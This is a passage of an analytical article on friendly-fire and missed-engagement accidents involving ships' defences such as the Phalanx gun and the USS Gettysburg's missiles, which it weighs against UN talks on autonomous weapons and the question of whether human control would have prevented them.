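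People arguing about autonomous weapons now have a more recent example than the 1991 incident. In March 2026 Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, without killing anyone. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the case to warn about automated weapons.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Work (2021) notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the lack of an agreed definition held the talks back. In 2019 the member states agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. They later asked their group of experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible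 agreement and to report to the Convention's review conference in late 2026.

At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. Many countries want a ban, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that have not joined them. The group discussing these weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

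In 2013 a UN report that called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons named the Phalanx as a system that needed more scrutiny, according to Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting*. Once talks on autonomous weapons began, they concentrated on future weapons. The UN's disarmament research institute wrote in 2017 that the discussion had not been about "these sorts of existing, already long deployed systems". Bode and Watts consider this focus a serious mistake, because how navies use existing guns shapes what governments will later accept as adequate control.

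The definition in drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2025 would still cover a Phalanx in automatic mode, because it described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. But the drafts would have prohibited only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and limited the rest, for example in their targets and in where and for how long they operate. A gun that defends its own ship against missiles could easily meet such limits. The laws of war exist mainly to protect civilians and others who are not fighting, so even a strict treaty might do little about a frigate accidentally hitting an allied battleship.

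## Other accidents with ships' defences

Ships' defences have hit friendly ships and aircraft on other occasions, sometimes firing automatically and sometimes on an officer's order. At least once, a ship's gun did not fire at real missiles. Four such accidents help test whether automatic fire was the real danger off Kuwait and whether human control would have been the remedy. Three involve the Phalanx, and in the fourth, from 2024, a captain decided to fire long-range missiles.

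### The El Paso and the Iwo Jima, 1989

The closest parallel to the Jarrett incident happened on 11 October 1989, when the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring a petty officer.

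Some accounts give the date as 13 October, but the Navy said at the time that Kirtley died on the Wednesday, which was the 11th. In its first statements, the Navy described the cause only as "unidentified objects" from the El Paso's gun, either shrapnel or shells. It did not mention the falling drone, so that detail has weaker support than the death itself, but it is plausible. A damaged drone keeps much of its forward speed for a few seconds, and if it was flying towards the El Paso, it could still have passed the Phalanx's tests for a target.

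The El Paso's second burst was not necessarily a malfunction either, because a falling drone can still be dangerous. In February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim's Phalanx hit a drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. The problem with the El Paso's second burst was its direction. A gun that follows a falling target points lower and lower, until a ship behind the target may be in the line of fire, as the Missouri may have been behind its own chaff.

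The usual account omits the gun's mode, but a gun that re-engages a target by itself is almost certainly in automatic engagement mode. If so, the accident shows that automatic fire can kill people on the ship's own side even when the computer has measured its target correctly.

It is less clear that a more attentive operator would have helped. A drone hit at 500 feet would reach the sea in about six seconds, leaving little time to notice the problem and switch the gun off. The people running the exercise had far more time beforehand to keep the Iwo Jima out of the area behind the drone. No real missile threatened either ship, so waiting would have done no harm. In mid-November, after a run of accidents, the Navy halted its activities to re-examine safety, but the usual accounts of the El Paso's burst cite no investigators' findings.

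### The Yūgiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri hit an American A-6 attack aircraft after a person gave the order to fire. The ship was taking part in RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The plane was towing a target about six feet long, at 340 knots and a height of 700 feet. The destroyer's crew was supposed to identify the plane, then find and shoot at the target behind it, The War Zone reports. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up. One needed surgery for cuts to his face.

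Officials halted live firing by the ships. Japanese defence officials said the gun's programming should have made it impossible to shoot down the plane (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). The inquiry that reported in October blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the A-6 to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to notice the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

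How far this explains the accident depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the plane, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back passes the same point about 25 seconds after the plane. The plane would have come within range well before the target, so an order given too early could only have sent shells at the plane. With a 100-metre cable, the gap would have been about half a second, too short for any gunnery officer to time an order. The longer distance fits the inquiry's finding better, and the Americans were more likely to know the distance because they were flying the plane.

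The Phalanx could not have corrected the officer's mistake, because the plane and the target had the same course and nearly the same speed, and the gun had no way to tell a friendly aircraft from anything else. The exercise depended on the officer to tell them apart, but he gave the order before the pilot had confirmed his position. A rule requiring that confirmation before anyone could authorise a burst might have prevented the accident. Requiring authorisation alone would not have, because the officer had given it.

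### The Stark, 1987

The frigate USS Stark, of the same class as the Jarrett, is the main example of a gun that did not fire when it was needed. On 17 May 1987 the Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, in which the United States was not a combatant, when an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Both hit the port side near the bridge. The first did not explode, but its fuel started a large fire. The second exploded about 30 seconds later. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, said the pilot had attacked the frigate because he mistook it for an Iranian tanker.

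The crew was tracking the aircraft on radar, and the captain, Glenn Brindel, had the ship radio it twice without getting an answer. The pilot fired the first missile from about 22 miles away, a distance an Exocet covers in nearly two minutes. About a minute before impact, the ship's receivers picked up an incoming missile for ten seconds. The crew probably had enough time to switch the gun to automatic, but nobody had expected an attack, and they did not sound the call to battle stations until the first missile struck.

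According to later reports, the Phalanx on USS Stark was in standby. Brindel, the ship's captain, gave a different account, and it is also disputed whether the crew had armed the decoy launchers. If the gun was in standby, the failure lay with the people who left it there, but if it was searching for targets and missed two missiles, the machine failed.

Automatic mode would have given the Stark's crew a chance they did not otherwise have, but it might not have saved the ship. Frigates of this class carried a single Phalanx on the hangar roof, towards the stern. It could swing 150 degrees to either side, which left an arc of about 60 degrees over the bow uncovered. The Stark did not turn to bring its weapons to bear on the missiles.

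The Navy's court of inquiry recommended a court-martial for Brindel, but the Navy reprimanded him and removed him from command instead. He retired at a lower rank and complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’*. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but a captain's choice of mode depends partly on what his superiors have told him about the threat, for the Jarrett's captain as much as for Brindel.

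### The Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in the early hours of 22 December 2024. It was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just launched drones and anti-ship missiles in response to American air strikes. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook them for missiles. The ship fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at each. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile destroyed it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

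No automatic gun was involved, and the Navy's investigators held the captain responsible. They wrote in a report released in December 2025 that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025.

But the people making the decision had bad information. The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and those on watch did not know it was down that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their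 positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The crew was also tired and had little practice with the rest of the group. Some of those on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred*. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists a "lack of forceful backup" as a cause, meaning that people who could have challenged the decision did not do so firmly enough.

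The investigators found that the captain had a real choice despite the faulty equipment, that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. That shot came 92 seconds after the first, which is longer than the likely flight time of the Silkworm that Iraq fired at the Missouri. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

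WHRO reports that the Gettysburg nearly fired on a third jet, but the crew stopped when somebody aboard shouted "abort", which is some evidence in favour of human control. The crew had time to stop because the ship was firing single missiles more than a minute apart. Nobody could do the same with a Phalanx burst, which is over in a few seconds.

The Gettysburg's troubles are an argument against connecting guns like the Phalanx to IFF, because they show that IFF can fail without the crew knowing. The Navy found that the software problem behind some of the Gettysburg's faults affected other ships too. A connection to IFF might have protected the A-6 in 1996, but it would not have helped the Missouri if the target was chaff, which does not reply to IFF.

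### Two kinds of error

The table sorts the four cases by whether the ship's defences fired when they should not have or failed to fire when they should have, and by who controlled the firing. It also includes the Jarrett for comparison.

| Ship and year | Error | Control of the firing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Did not fire at a real attack | Crew left the gun in standby, according to later reports | 37 |
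| El Paso, 1989 | Hit a friendly ship | Almost certainly automatic | 1 |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Hit a friendly ship | Automatic, according to the Department of Defense | None |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Hit a friendly aircraft | Gunnery officer's order | None |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Hit one friendly aircraft, narrowly missed another | Captain's decision | None |

A third type of accident happened in May 1994, when the Phalanx aboard the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired two rounds during a maintenance test in port at Pearl Harbor. Navy investigators found that the gun fired because nobody had properly inspected it for leftover ammunition.

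Ships have hit their own side both with and without a human order, so automatic fire cannot be the whole explanation. In the El Paso, Yūgiri and Gettysburg accidents, nobody made sure where the friendly ship or aircraft was before the weapon fired. A human decision helps if the person has that information and the time to use it. The Yūgiri's gunnery officer could have got it by radio. The Gettysburg's captain could have had much of it, but his crew did not pass it on.

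Choosing a mode to avoid one error also makes the other more likely. A gun left in standby is very unlikely to hit a friend but is useless against a surprise attack, and automatic mode does the reverse. A captain who has just read about the Stark will lean towards automatic, while one who has just read about the Iwo Jima may not. Better information about where friendly forces are can reduce the risk of hitting them without weakening the defence against surprise attack, which is a good reason to improve it before arguing about the mode.

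The death tolls, 37 when a gun did not fire and one when a gun fired wrongly, are only weak evidence for automatic mode. The A-6's crew might easily have died, and a mistaken shot at an airliner, like the one that destroyed Iran Air 655, can kill far more people than the attack on the Stark did.

### Why these cases give no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a count of the times one could have happened. The count of accidents is incomplete because a burst that falls harmlessly into the sea leaves much less trace than one that hits a battleship, and people remember the cases with deaths, damage or embarrassment. Successes also get less attention, such as when USS Gravely's Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile within about a mile of the ship in January 2024.

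The number of hours that Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode near friendly ships or aircraft is missing. The El Paso and Jarrett accidents would look alarming if the total were ten thousand hours, but would suggest a very safe gun if it were ten million.

The Red Sea campaign has better figures than most, but they still do not give a reliable rate of mistaken firings. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and Breaking Defense (2025) describes carrier groups shooting down hundreds of drones and missiles. Dividing the Gettysburg's two mistaken shots by 200 gives one per cent, but this means little because some attacks involved several missiles and a ship can mistake a friendly jet for a missile when nobody is attacking. As with the Patriot in 2003, friendly aircraft must have come within reach far more often than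 the enemy attacked. The Gettysburg also fired on a captain's decision, so even a reliable rate for that campaign would not show how often an automatic gun makes the same mistake.
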